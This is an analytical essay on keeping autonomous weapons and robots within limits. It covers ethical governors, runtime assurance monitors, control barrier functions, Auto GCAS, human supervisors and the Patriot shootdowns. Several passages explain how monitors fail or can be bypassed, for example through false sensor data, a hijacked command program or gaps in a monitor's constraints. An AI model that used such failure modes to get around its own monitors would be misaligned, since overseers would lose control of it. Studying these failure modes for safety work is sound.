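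Each rule in the governor is a short record containing a plain-language description, the rule's origin, a marker for whether it is active, and a logical expression that a computer can evaluate. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders about when its forces may fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. For example, one prohibition protects cultural property. If the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark, the rule's logical expression is true and the robot may not fire.

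When the robot's main software proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It converts sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
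4. It looks for an obligation to attack. If there is none, it also blocks the attack.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If all of them would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire.

When a rule blocks an attack, the governor reports that rule to the planning software and the operator. The system holds fire by default, and can attack only if no rule prohibits the attack and it has a positive instruction to engage.

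Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Its designers had set the main software to attack any enemy it identified, so it ordered a strike. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The mission's settings permitted limited civilian harm, so the governor accepted a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might still have killed the people in the taxi.

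These demonstrations showed that a program can apply such rules to a proposed attack and find a less harmful alternative, but not that a real aircraft could supply the facts the rules require. Arkin and colleagues assumed accurate target identification, which they acknowledged was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to eventually surpass people at it, thanks to better sensors and faster processing.

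The researchers also designed a limit on accumulated harm. After each strike, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the damage is much worse than predicted, the robot increases a number that the researchers called "guilt", although they stressed that the robot feels nothing. Criticism from operators can also raise the number. As the number rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot may only scout until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding this restriction.

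A rising guilt level could restrain an aircraft with many weapons, but not the patrol drone, which would already have used its only bomb in its first mistake. The researchers chose the numbers in their simulation arbitrarily. They also made guilt rise more slowly on important missions, so the same civilian deaths would restrict the robot less when its commanders most wanted it to keep fighting.

### Enforcing rules on a care robot

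More recent work has tested this kind of rule enforcement on real robots, though not on weapons. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a system called SLEEC@run.time, where SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. They applied it to a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet.

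Each rule has a default response and may have exceptions. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs a nurse. The robot's own software plans its ordinary work. A separate program monitors the conditions named in the rules and, when one is met, sends the robot a task that overrides its plan. Staff can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the software.

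The researchers wrote nine rules and revised them after interviews with four experts. They then ran 750 test cases with random conditions, and the system selected the expected response in every case. The system took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The patrol drone would fly about three metres during the longest delay, which would use very little of the 40 seconds between identification and release. Evaluating the rules themselves took less than two milliseconds on average, but in much larger artificial rule sets this time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

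The perfect score shows that the software followed its rules in these tests, but not that the rules were good, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the rules themselves. They also fed simulated conditions into the system, so the robot did not have to recognise a tired or sleeping patient.

One of the nine rules illustrates the difference. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. In the formal version, the software checks each exception only if all the earlier ones apply. So a patient who finishes every repetition and then feels ill would get the next exercise, and the test would mark this as correct.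 De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately placed the check for physical problems late to avoid needless interruptions, and left severe problems to the robot's main software. They also warned that an incomplete set of rules could let the robot behave unacceptably.

The team also put this rule on a real humanoid robot, which responded correctly in a demonstration. This is good evidence that engineers can add such a layer to an existing machine.

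*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the approach to legal authority. The proposal would attach machine-readable legal instruments to AI agents, including autonomous weapons, and evaluate each act against those instruments as it happens. A military mission plan could be one such instrument. The proposal has not yet been empirically validated, and the paper lists this among its open questions.

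### Judgements that are hard to encode

The most important rules of war are also some of the hardest to write as conditions. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues argued that neither quantity is easy to measure and that there is no fixed rate of exchange between them. Arkin's governor instead uses a level of military importance for each target to determine how much civilian harm to allow. A person still has to make the moral judgement, but does so before the flight, without seeing the people it will affect.

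The status of a target can also change. Boulanin and colleagues gave the example of a house that is a lawful target while enemy soldiers use it and stops being one when they leave. Surrender also changes a target's status. Arkin's governor has an instruction to hold fire and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner, but this helps only if the robot recognises the surrender. Programmers could teach it to recognise a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues replied that this would still remove a person's freedom to adapt to circumstances or show mercy when the law does not require it.

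Designers can respond with conservative defaults. If the drone may attack only when it predicts no civilian harm, it does not have to weigh that harm against military advantage. If it must treat any possible surrender as real, it only has to detect that surrender is possible. These defaults make some attacks safer but cause the drone to reject many lawful ones. If the drone correctly confirms each of the three conditions that depend on interpretation for 90% of lawful targets, and its errors are independent, it will attack only 0.9³, or about 73%, of those targets. An enemy that learns the defaults can reduce this share further, for instance by hanging white sheets on its vehicles.

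Conservative defaults also work only when the software detects uncertainty. The drone has a clear image of the villagers' carrier, and that vehicle is in the library, so nothing triggers the default.

The other response is to choose narrower missions. Boulanin and colleagues accepted that a user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching the target description is a lawful target. That assumption could hold for warships and incoming missiles, which are military by nature, as long as their status will not change during the operation. A bridge would not qualify, because it may be a lawful target one day and an ordinary road the next.

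Boulanin and colleagues reported that some experts think better technology could eventually handle most of these judgements, while others think the law requires people to make them, however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted that, at a minimum, users should control the weapon's settings, its surroundings and its interaction with people. Boulanin and colleagues doubted that limits on the weapon alone would be enough in most modern combat, and thought human supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings. That seems right for a drone over inhabited country, since CAPTOR is a good counterexample only for missions as narrow as its own.

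### When holding fire causes harm

A machine that never fires complies with every prohibition on firing. Arkin has argued that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they do not need to protect themselves. But a warship's air-defence system has to protect the ship's crew, so holding fire is riskier for it than for a patrol drone.

Suppose a missile is 15 km from a warship and approaching at 300 metres a second, which gives the crew 50 seconds. If the ship's system may fire only when its identification score is at least 0.95, and radar reflections from the waves reduce the score to 0.90, the system will hold fire and the missile will hit. In Arkin's governor, an obligation to defend the ship would not help, because the governor checks obligations only after establishing that the attack passes the test of certainty and violates no prohibition.

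Firing whenever there is doubt would be no safer. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes the shootdown to overloaded human commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it, but an automatic rule to fire when in doubt could cause the same kind of disaster.

No single default is always safest, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that the approaching object is a missile rather than an airliner. Suppose a missile would kill *M* people on the ship if it got through, an airliner would carry *C* people, and the ship's interceptor always hits. Holding fire then results in *pM* expected deaths and firing results in (1 − *p*)*C*, so firing causes fewer expected deaths when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*). If *C* and *M* are both 290, the threshold is 50%. If the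 missile would kill only 30 sailors, the threshold rises to about 91%. The calculation treats the deaths of sailors and passengers as equally bad, which many people would dispute, but the threshold would also depend on who is at risk under any other weighting.

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by using conditions that the ship can measure. Radar can show that an object is flying towards the ship ten metres above the waves at 300 metres a second. No airliner flies like that in normal service, so the system can fire without a subtle judgement about what the object is. That judgement is harder when the object's height and speed are within reach of both aircraft and missiles.

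For those cases, the rules can include a deadline and a fallback. SLEEC@run.time provides a format for such rules, with the example of a robot that must gently wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes or else alert a nurse. The ship's rule might be to get an operator's decision within ten seconds, and otherwise fire only at objects that are both very low and very fast. Operators of Patriot and of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, can already switch between automatic and human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Any such rule requires the commander to decide before an attack which ambiguous objects the ship will allow to come closer, and to accept that one of them may be a missile.

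## Monitors that take control before a limit is crossed

The patrol drone can obey the rule "no bomb may land outside the square" at the last instant, because keeping the bomb on its rack takes no time or distance. It cannot wait that long to obey the rule "stay inside the square". A drone one metre from the line and flying towards it at 30 metres a second has not broken the rule yet, but nothing can keep it inside. A monitor for this kind of limit has to act while the drone still has room to stop or turn.

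*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) described runtime assurance, the use of such monitors, as a filter between a main controller and the machine. The main controller may be a person, ordinary software or a neural network. The filter passes the controller's commands through unchanged unless they would lead to a breach, in which case it adjusts or replaces them.

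### The Simplex architecture

The classic design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to install new control software on running systems without risking an accident. It has four parts:

- The main controller does the useful work, such as planning the drone's search. It may be too complex for anyone to verify.
- The fallback controller does one simple thing, such as turning away from the line and circling. Engineers can verify it thoroughly because it does so little.
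- The monitor measures the drone's position and speed and predicts whether the fallback controller could still keep it inside the square.
- The switch gives control to one controller or the other.

At each check, the monitor works out where the drone could be by the next check. If the fallback controller could still keep it within the limit from there, the main controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

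This rule relies on a distinction that Hobbs and colleagues draw between two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system within the limits indefinitely. In their example, a car is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. The size of the safe set depends on the fallback controller. In the car example, better brakes would enlarge the safe set but leave the constraint set unchanged.

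The monitor does not need to know how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This helps with licences, where a software update can invalidate the evidence. The patrol drone's manufacturer could replace the drone's search software every week, and the guarantee about the boundary would still hold.

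But the guarantee covers only the boundary. A drone whose search software kept steering towards the line would stay inside the square but find very little. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. If the fallback controller returned control as soon as the drone was a safe distance from the line, the main controller might head for the line again, and the two would alternate every few seconds. A simple remedy is to set two distances from the line. The fallback controller takes over at the shorter distance and returns control only when the drone reaches the much longer one.

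### How far from the line the monitor must act

Suppose the patrol drone is a rotorcraft that can brake to a hover. It flies straight towards the boundary at 30 metres a second and can slow down by 5 metres a second every second. It starts to slow down half a second after it reaches the critical point. This delay includes the interval between checks, the computation and the response of the motors. The drone's measured position may be wrong by up to 20 metres.

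If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay, *a* the braking and *e* the position error, the monitor must act at a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

During the delay, the drone travels 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres. Braking takes 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres. With 20 metres for the position error, the total is 125 metres, which the drone would cover in just over four seconds at full speed.

The delay term grows in proportion to speed, but the braking term grows with the square of speed. The table shows the required distance for other speeds and delays, assuming the same brakes and position error.

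| Speed | 0.5 s delay | 2 s delay | 5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 50 m | 72.5 m | 117.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 125 m | 170 m | 260 m |
| 60 m/s | 410 m | 500 m | 680 m |

At 30 metres a second, every extra second of delay adds 30 metres to the distance. With the shortest delay, doubling the speed to 60 more than triples the distance. The distance depends on speed over the ground, so a tailwind of 10 metres a second would raise it from 125 to 200 metres.

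A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, its turning circle has a radius of *v*²/*a*, or 180 metres. It keeps getting closer to the line until it has turned 90 degrees, so it needs 15 + 180 + 20 = 215 metres.

In a square 10 km wide, the rotorcraft could use about 95% of the area even if it never went within 125 metres of any edge. In practice it can go closer, because when it flies parallel to an edge it has no speed towards that edge and needs only the 20 metres for position error. The same margins would be much more restrictive in a narrow corridor between two villages.

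### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. Control barrier functions allow a gentler correction. The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x* that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The safe set is then every state where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The system stays inside if every command satisfies

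d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. The function α increases with *h* and equals zero when *h* is zero; designers often set it to a constant multiple of *h*. *h* can fall quickly when the system is far from the edge, only slowly when it is close, and not at all when it is on the edge, so the system cannot cross.

For the rotorcraft, let *D* be its distance from the line after subtracting the 35 metres for delay and position error. Braking from speed *v* takes *v*²/10 metres, so a suitable function is

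*h* = *D* − *v*²/10

This is the distance the drone has to spare before it must brake at full strength. If *u* is its acceleration towards the line, which is negative when it brakes, then *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *u*/5). Choosing α(*h*) = 0.5*h* and rearranging the condition gives

*u* ≤ 5(0.5*h*/*v* − 1)

If the drone is flying at the line at 30 metres a second, the condition has these effects:

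| Distance from the line | *h* | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| 245 m | 120 m | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s² |
| 185 m | 60 m | Hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 155 m | 30 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 125 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

The filter then chooses the command *u* that satisfies the condition with the smallest correction, measured by (*u* − *u*_des)², where *u*_des is the main controller's command. If the search software commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the drone is 155 metres away, the filter makes the drone brake at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the software is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. With several controls and limits, this becomes a small optimisation problem that the computer solves many times a second.

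The function *h* has to account for the machine's physical limits. Suppose the designer had used only the distance to the line as *h*, with the same α. The condition would let the drone fly at 30 metres a second until it was 60 metres away, and would then require it to brake at 15 m/s². That is three times harder than the drone can brake, so it would cross the line even though the mathematics was correct.

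### The ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It is a switching system like Simplex, but its main controller is a human pilot. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.

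Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover but could not fly the student's aircraft himself. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

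Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it also saved three F-22s. Rescues of unconscious pilots are strong evidence that the system prevents crashes, because an unconscious pilot cannot end a dive. Popular Science reported two such cases over Nevada, in which the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground and the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

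Auto GCAS addresses a common kind of accident, in which an aircraft under control flies into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 87 F-16s and 69 people were lost this way between 1979 and the years just before the system entered service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and states that the system can prevent 98% of them. The 98% figure comes from the laboratory that developed the system, and it cannot be confirmed from the number of saves, which leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

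Pilots will not tolerate a system that takes control from them unless it rarely does so unnecessarily. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that six earlier systems, which only warned pilots that they were too close to the ground, had left the accident rate unchanged, and that pilots ignored them or switched them off. The Air Force therefore required Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, according to Air Combat Command. Edwards Air Force Base reported that engineers had adjusted the system's path predictions and altitude buffers since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unwanted activations.

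There is little public data on unwanted activations. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, quotes a test squadron pilot who counted three in 1,000 hours of the squadron's flying. At that rate, a pilot who flew 200 hours a year would have one about every 20 months. But with only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000 hours, and a test squadron flies differently from an ordinary one.

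The same pilot mentioned an activation over rising terrain during a strafing run, in which an aircraft dives to fire its gun at the ground. Yet the system's first save also came during a strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A larger safety buffer would probably have interrupted more good attacks, and a smaller one might have failed to save the pilot in that attack.

The technology is still spreading. Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin installing it on two more types of aircraft, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel's F-16s would soon have it.

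### Flight tests of barrier functions

Auto GCAS protects against one danger by taking over completely. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Guardrails, a more gradual system that enforced several limits at once. They flew it on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for testing flight software. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

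An aircraft's motion is too complicated for a short formula like the rotorcraft's, so Guardrails repeatedly simulates an escape in which the aircraft immediately begins a level 180-degree turn. The value of *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have from any limit during the turn, or its margin from a known safe state at the end, whichever is lower.

Guardrails then blends two commands instead of searching for the smallest correction. If λ is its share of control, the aircraft receives

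(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the escape command

The share λ equals e^(−β*h*), where β is a constant the designer chooses. When *h* is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As *h* approaches zero, λ approaches one and the escape turn takes over.

The team made five flights in September 2024 and completed 14 test points with a human pilot at the controls. The pilot tried to break the limits, for example by flying at an invisible fence, banking towards it and pushing down towards an artificial floor at 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft above the floor, below a ceiling and on the correct side of the fence. The artificial floor let the team test the monitor thousands of feet above the ground.

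The aircraft slightly exceeded one limit, although Singletary and colleagues reported complete success. The limit on the pilot was 4 g. When he pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails held the *commanded* force to 4 g, but the measured force went a fraction of a g higher. The real controls responded in a more complicated way than the mathematical model assumed. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. The researchers could have prevented the excess by setting a lower commanded limit or using a better model.

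The flights also showed a trade-off in sharing control. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between him and the escape command. Giving Guardrails more control near the limit would have reduced this, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some authority. The system also started intervening relatively far from the floor, which left the pilot less room to fly freely.

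These results are good evidence that barrier functions can work on a fast aircraft, but weak evidence about how often they fail. Even if the 14 test points were independent samples of ordinary use, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. The tests were harder than ordinary use in that the pilot was trying to defeat the system, but he could also switch it off and fly the aircraft himself. The patrol drone has no pilot aboard who could do that.

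### Monitoring the whole mission

A machine can stay within every physical limit and still fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to pass through certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. They inserted faults into its high-level commands, so that it might skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area without hitting anything.

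Their monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission, and a fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The researchers ran each method 108 times with the same traffic and faults:

| Method | Missions completed | Runs that entered a restricted area | Mission faults detected |
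|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 31% | 0% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 31% | 0% |
| Mission-level monitor | 73% | 15% | 59% |

The Simplex monitor detected no mission faults because it checked only for driving dangers such as collisions. It worked as designed, but its checks did not cover checkpoints or restricted areas. The mission-level monitor did much better, although the vehicle still entered a restricted area in 15% of runs. For an armed drone, the equivalent might be flying into a neighbouring country.

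The car completed 52% of its missions when the monitor predicted one step ahead, and 72% when it predicted four. Predicting eight steps ahead added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands. This rate rose and then fell as the prediction grew longer, which suggests that there were too few runs to measure it well.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the monitor. In all of them the fallback controller took over but could not rescue the mission, often because of heavy traffic. They concluded that weak recovery was the main problem. Late or missed detection contributed in nine of the 30. Similarly, the patrol drone's "turn away and circle" fallback will keep it inside its square, but will not help if it has already used the fuel it needs to get home.

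### A standard for the design, and common practice

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has turned the basic design into a standard for aircraft, F3269. The first version, published in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard is for "complex functions", such as software that uses machine learning, which are hard to certify by conventional methods. It surrounds the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, much as in Simplex. Engineers must also assure the sensor data that the monitor relies on.

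Developers then do their most rigorous work on these surrounding parts, in proportion to the harm a failure could cause. F3269 describes how to build the protection, but the designer chooses the limits for a particular aircraft. A drone could therefore comply with F3269 and still have no limit on whom it attacks.

Developers have often used simpler arrangements. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, reported a survey that they had conducted in 2019. The largest group of participants worked in the space industry, and 13% worked on military systems. Only 34 people answered the questions about monitoring:

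| How they monitored the system | Share | How they handled violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked variables against set ranges | 29% | Notified an operator | 30% |
| Monitored requirements | 21% | Handed control to an operator | 20% |
| Checked that actions had the intended effect | 16% | Had the system act by itself | 16% |

The percentages for each question add up to about 100 even though participants could choose several answers, so they are probably shares of all answers rather than of participants. About half the answers on handling violations relied on a person, who may be unavailable when a radio link fails. The survey is also old for this field, and only 12% of the autonomous components that participants described used machine learning, so current practice may be quite different.

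### What the guarantee depends on

A proof that the drone will stay inside its square applies to a mathematical model of the drone. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. If ice on the rotors cut the drone's braking from 5 to 3 m/s², it would need 150 metres to stop instead of 90, and a monitor that acted at 125 metres would be too late. Designers can plan for the worst braking they consider possible, which would mean acting at 185 metres on every flight, but this still protects only against conditions they considered.

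The monitor also needs accurate measurements. The 20-metre allowance covers ordinary navigation errors, but not the fault in which the reported position drifts by two kilometres. The monitor could then calculate that the drone was 125 metres inside the line when it was nearly two kilometres outside. A second, independent source of position would help, because a large disagreement between the two could trigger the fallback controller. Auto GCAS similarly relies on satellite navigation and a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL.

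A safe state must also exist and be within reach. The drone can hover or circle only while it has fuel, and turning away from the line may take it into a hillside or another aircraft. Limits can therefore conflict even when each has a good fallback. In an interview for *Air Force Researcher Impacts Community with Runtime Assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), Kerianne Hobbs, the tutorial's lead author, called combining several safety systems one of the biggest challenges in the field. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a US Air Force handbook, adds that the fallback controller must become more capable as the system's tasks become more complicated. This weakens one of the main attractions of Simplex, a fallback simple enough to verify.

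Finally, someone has to draw the boundary correctly. If an officer swaps two digits in the coordinates of one corner, the monitor will enforce the wrong boundary. Livermore and Leonard note that the line between safe and unsafe is often "blurry" and hard to determine in advance. They also warn testers that unexpected behaviour is not necessarily wrong, so a monitor that stopped everything unusual would stop some of the good solutions that make autonomy useful.

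The monitor's own software can also contain errors. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn descriptions of monitors into working code for experimental vehicles. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a program that proves whether the code matches the description, and found several bugs in Copilot. In one, a function that should have returned 0 for an input of 0 returned 1 in the generated code. Copilot's developers have fixed these bugs. The proof shows only that the code matches the description, so people must still check that the description expresses what they want.

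Even a correct monitor may depend on faulty equipment. In April 2026 a prototype of the YFQ-42, an unmanned combat aircraft, crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. If a main controller and a fallback controller send their commands through the same autopilot, switching controllers will not correct an autopilot fault.

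The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomy recommends runtime assurance but lists five drawbacks. It makes the system more complex, requires computing power that may slow the system down, and adds further overhead by observing the running software. It must itself be verified and validated. It also requires engineers to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time, which the guidebook considers a significant challenge. The extra computing load affects safety directly. If the monitor shared a processor with the patrol drone's image software and its delay rose from half a second to one second, the drone would need another 15 metres to stop.

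The same guidebook goes too far when it states that runtime assurance "ensures the ethical deployment of autonomous systems" by enforcing predefined safety constraints. A monitor can prevent only the harms that its constraints describe, and the attack on the excavator would satisfy any constraint that relied on the faulty target library.

### Why wrongful attacks are harder to monitor than ground collisions

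Auto GCAS has several advantages that a monitor for wrongful attacks would lack. The ground does not move, so surveyors can map it years before a flight. The system can use physics to predict the aircraft's path accurately for the few seconds that matter. A pilot almost never has a good reason to hit the ground, so the limit needs no exceptions. Climbing is nearly always safe, and an unnecessary climb usually does nothing worse than spoil a manoeuvre.

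Stopping a wrongful attack is easier in one respect, because the drone needs no braking distance to hold its fire and can cancel a bomb drop up to the instant of release. The difficulty is finding a function *h* that becomes negative when an attack would be wrong.

A designer might define *h* as the distance from the expected point of impact to the nearest civilian, minus 200 metres. The computer could calculate this easily if it had every civilian's location. But if the camera missed a family under a roof and the nearest person it detected was a kilometre away, *h* would equal 800 metres. The monitor would calculate a large safety margin because of the same error it was supposed to catch. Auto GCAS could make a similar mistake if its map omitted a hill. Surveyors can correct that map before the next flight, but a map made in advance would not show a family that arrived an hour ago.

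The designer could add a second monitor to detect images unlike those in the drone's training data, but an image of an ordinary roof may not look unusual even if a family is underneath. Even a perfect image might not protect the people aboard the villagers' carrier, because if the monitor classifies them as enemy soldiers based on their vehicle, *h* will stay positive until the bomb hits them.

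## Human supervisors who watch and stop the system

An operator watching the villagers' carrier on video might notice two men lifting a stretcher through its rear door, realise that the attack makes no sense and call it off. The operator doesn't need a written rule about stretchers to do this, because the operator already knows what they are for.

The main attraction of having a human on the loop is that people can often tell something is wrong before they can name the rule it breaks, whereas an automated monitor checks only what its designers thought to include. People can also improvise. When a Fire Scout drone failed to make its programmed return and flew towards Washington, its operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

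People can also use information from outside the machine. The drone's operator may have heard at a briefing that the enemy abandoned several carriers overnight, or be able to phone a friendly unit near the road. The Register (2004) quotes an account from the Iraq war in which a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer of the Patriot air-defence system, ran into a room and shouted "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Most software has no way to receive a warning like that.

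Finally, a supervisor can be held accountable for a decision. Investigators can ask what the supervisor saw and why the attack went ahead, and a supervisor who expects those questions has a reason to be careful.

### Scharre's fail-safe argument

These arguments assume that the supervisor judges well. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes a case for human involvement that depends less on good judgement. Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, accepts that people make mistakes and that machines may outperform them in normal conditions. But a semi-autonomous weapon needs a person's approval for each engagement. If it starts to attack the wrong things, that person can withhold further approval, which makes the approval step a "natural fail-safe". An autonomous weapon with the same fault might keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition.

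Suppose a drone carries twenty munitions and mistakes buses for troop carriers. An operator who wrongly approves the first attack may see the wreckage of a bus and refuse the second, so one bus is destroyed instead of twenty.

Scharre acknowledged that operators may not realise a system is failing until after it has failed, when they can only limit the damage. Limiting the damage is little help with the patrol drone, because it carries only one bomb. An approval step could still save the people in the carrier, but only if the operator spots the mistake before approving the strike, which again requires good judgement.

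The argument is also weaker for a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous drone will not attack if its operator looks away for 40 seconds, but a supervised autonomous drone will drop its bomb. Scharre warned that supervising a fast system can be an "illusion of control". He gave the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, whose inattentive driver is supposed to grab the wheel when something goes wrong.

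### What a supervisor needs

Effective supervision requires at least five things:

- **Information about intent.** A map that shows the drone circling does not tell the operator whether it is searching or preparing to attack. The operator needs to know which vehicle the drone has chosen, what it has classified the vehicle as, and when it will release the bomb.
- **A known normal pattern.** An operator can notice odd behaviour only by comparing it with what the system usually does. This is harder when the drone plans a new route every time. Scharre noted that more complex systems can be difficult to predict even for well-trained operators.
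- **Enough time.** The patrol drone's operator has at most the 40 seconds between identification and release.
- **A working stop control.** The order has to reach the drone and take effect even if the drone's main software is faulty. A lost link removes this control altogether.
- **Authority to use it.** An operator who needs a superior's permission to cancel an attack, or who expects punishment for cancelling a good one, may hesitate for too long.

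Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) showed in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* why the stop control should be separate from the software it stops. They simulated two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast against intruding drones, and gave each vehicle an automatic safety board that could veto dangerous commands. A simulated attacker then took over the program that sent commands to a vehicle. The veto prevented no collisions when it had to be carried out by that program, but prevented all of them when the researchers put an independent gate between the program and the autopilot. A human operator's stop order needs a similar path around the main software.

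In the same simulation, each human authorisation applied to only one threat and expired after 15 seconds. For the patrol drone, a rule like this would keep an operator's approval of an attack on one vehicle from carrying over to the next. The system launched no missions in any of the 60 runs in which its evidence conflicted or was out of step in time, or the supervisor withheld authorisation. But Borghoff and colleagues set the supervisor's decision in advance, so the runs show that the software obeyed a refusal, not whether a real supervisor would refuse at the right moment.

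### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft. The shootdown of a British Tornado has the more detailed public account, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

On 22 March, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles partly by their flight profile, and the Tornado's descent met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

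The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Patriot sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed both of the Tornado's airmen.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement for self-defence. The inquiry found that several earlier problems had left them poorly placed to recognise the mistake:

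- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit revealed it.
- The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries but did not have the codes for the unencrypted ones that all coalition aircraft could answer. If the Tornado's equipment had lost power completely, these codes might not have helped.
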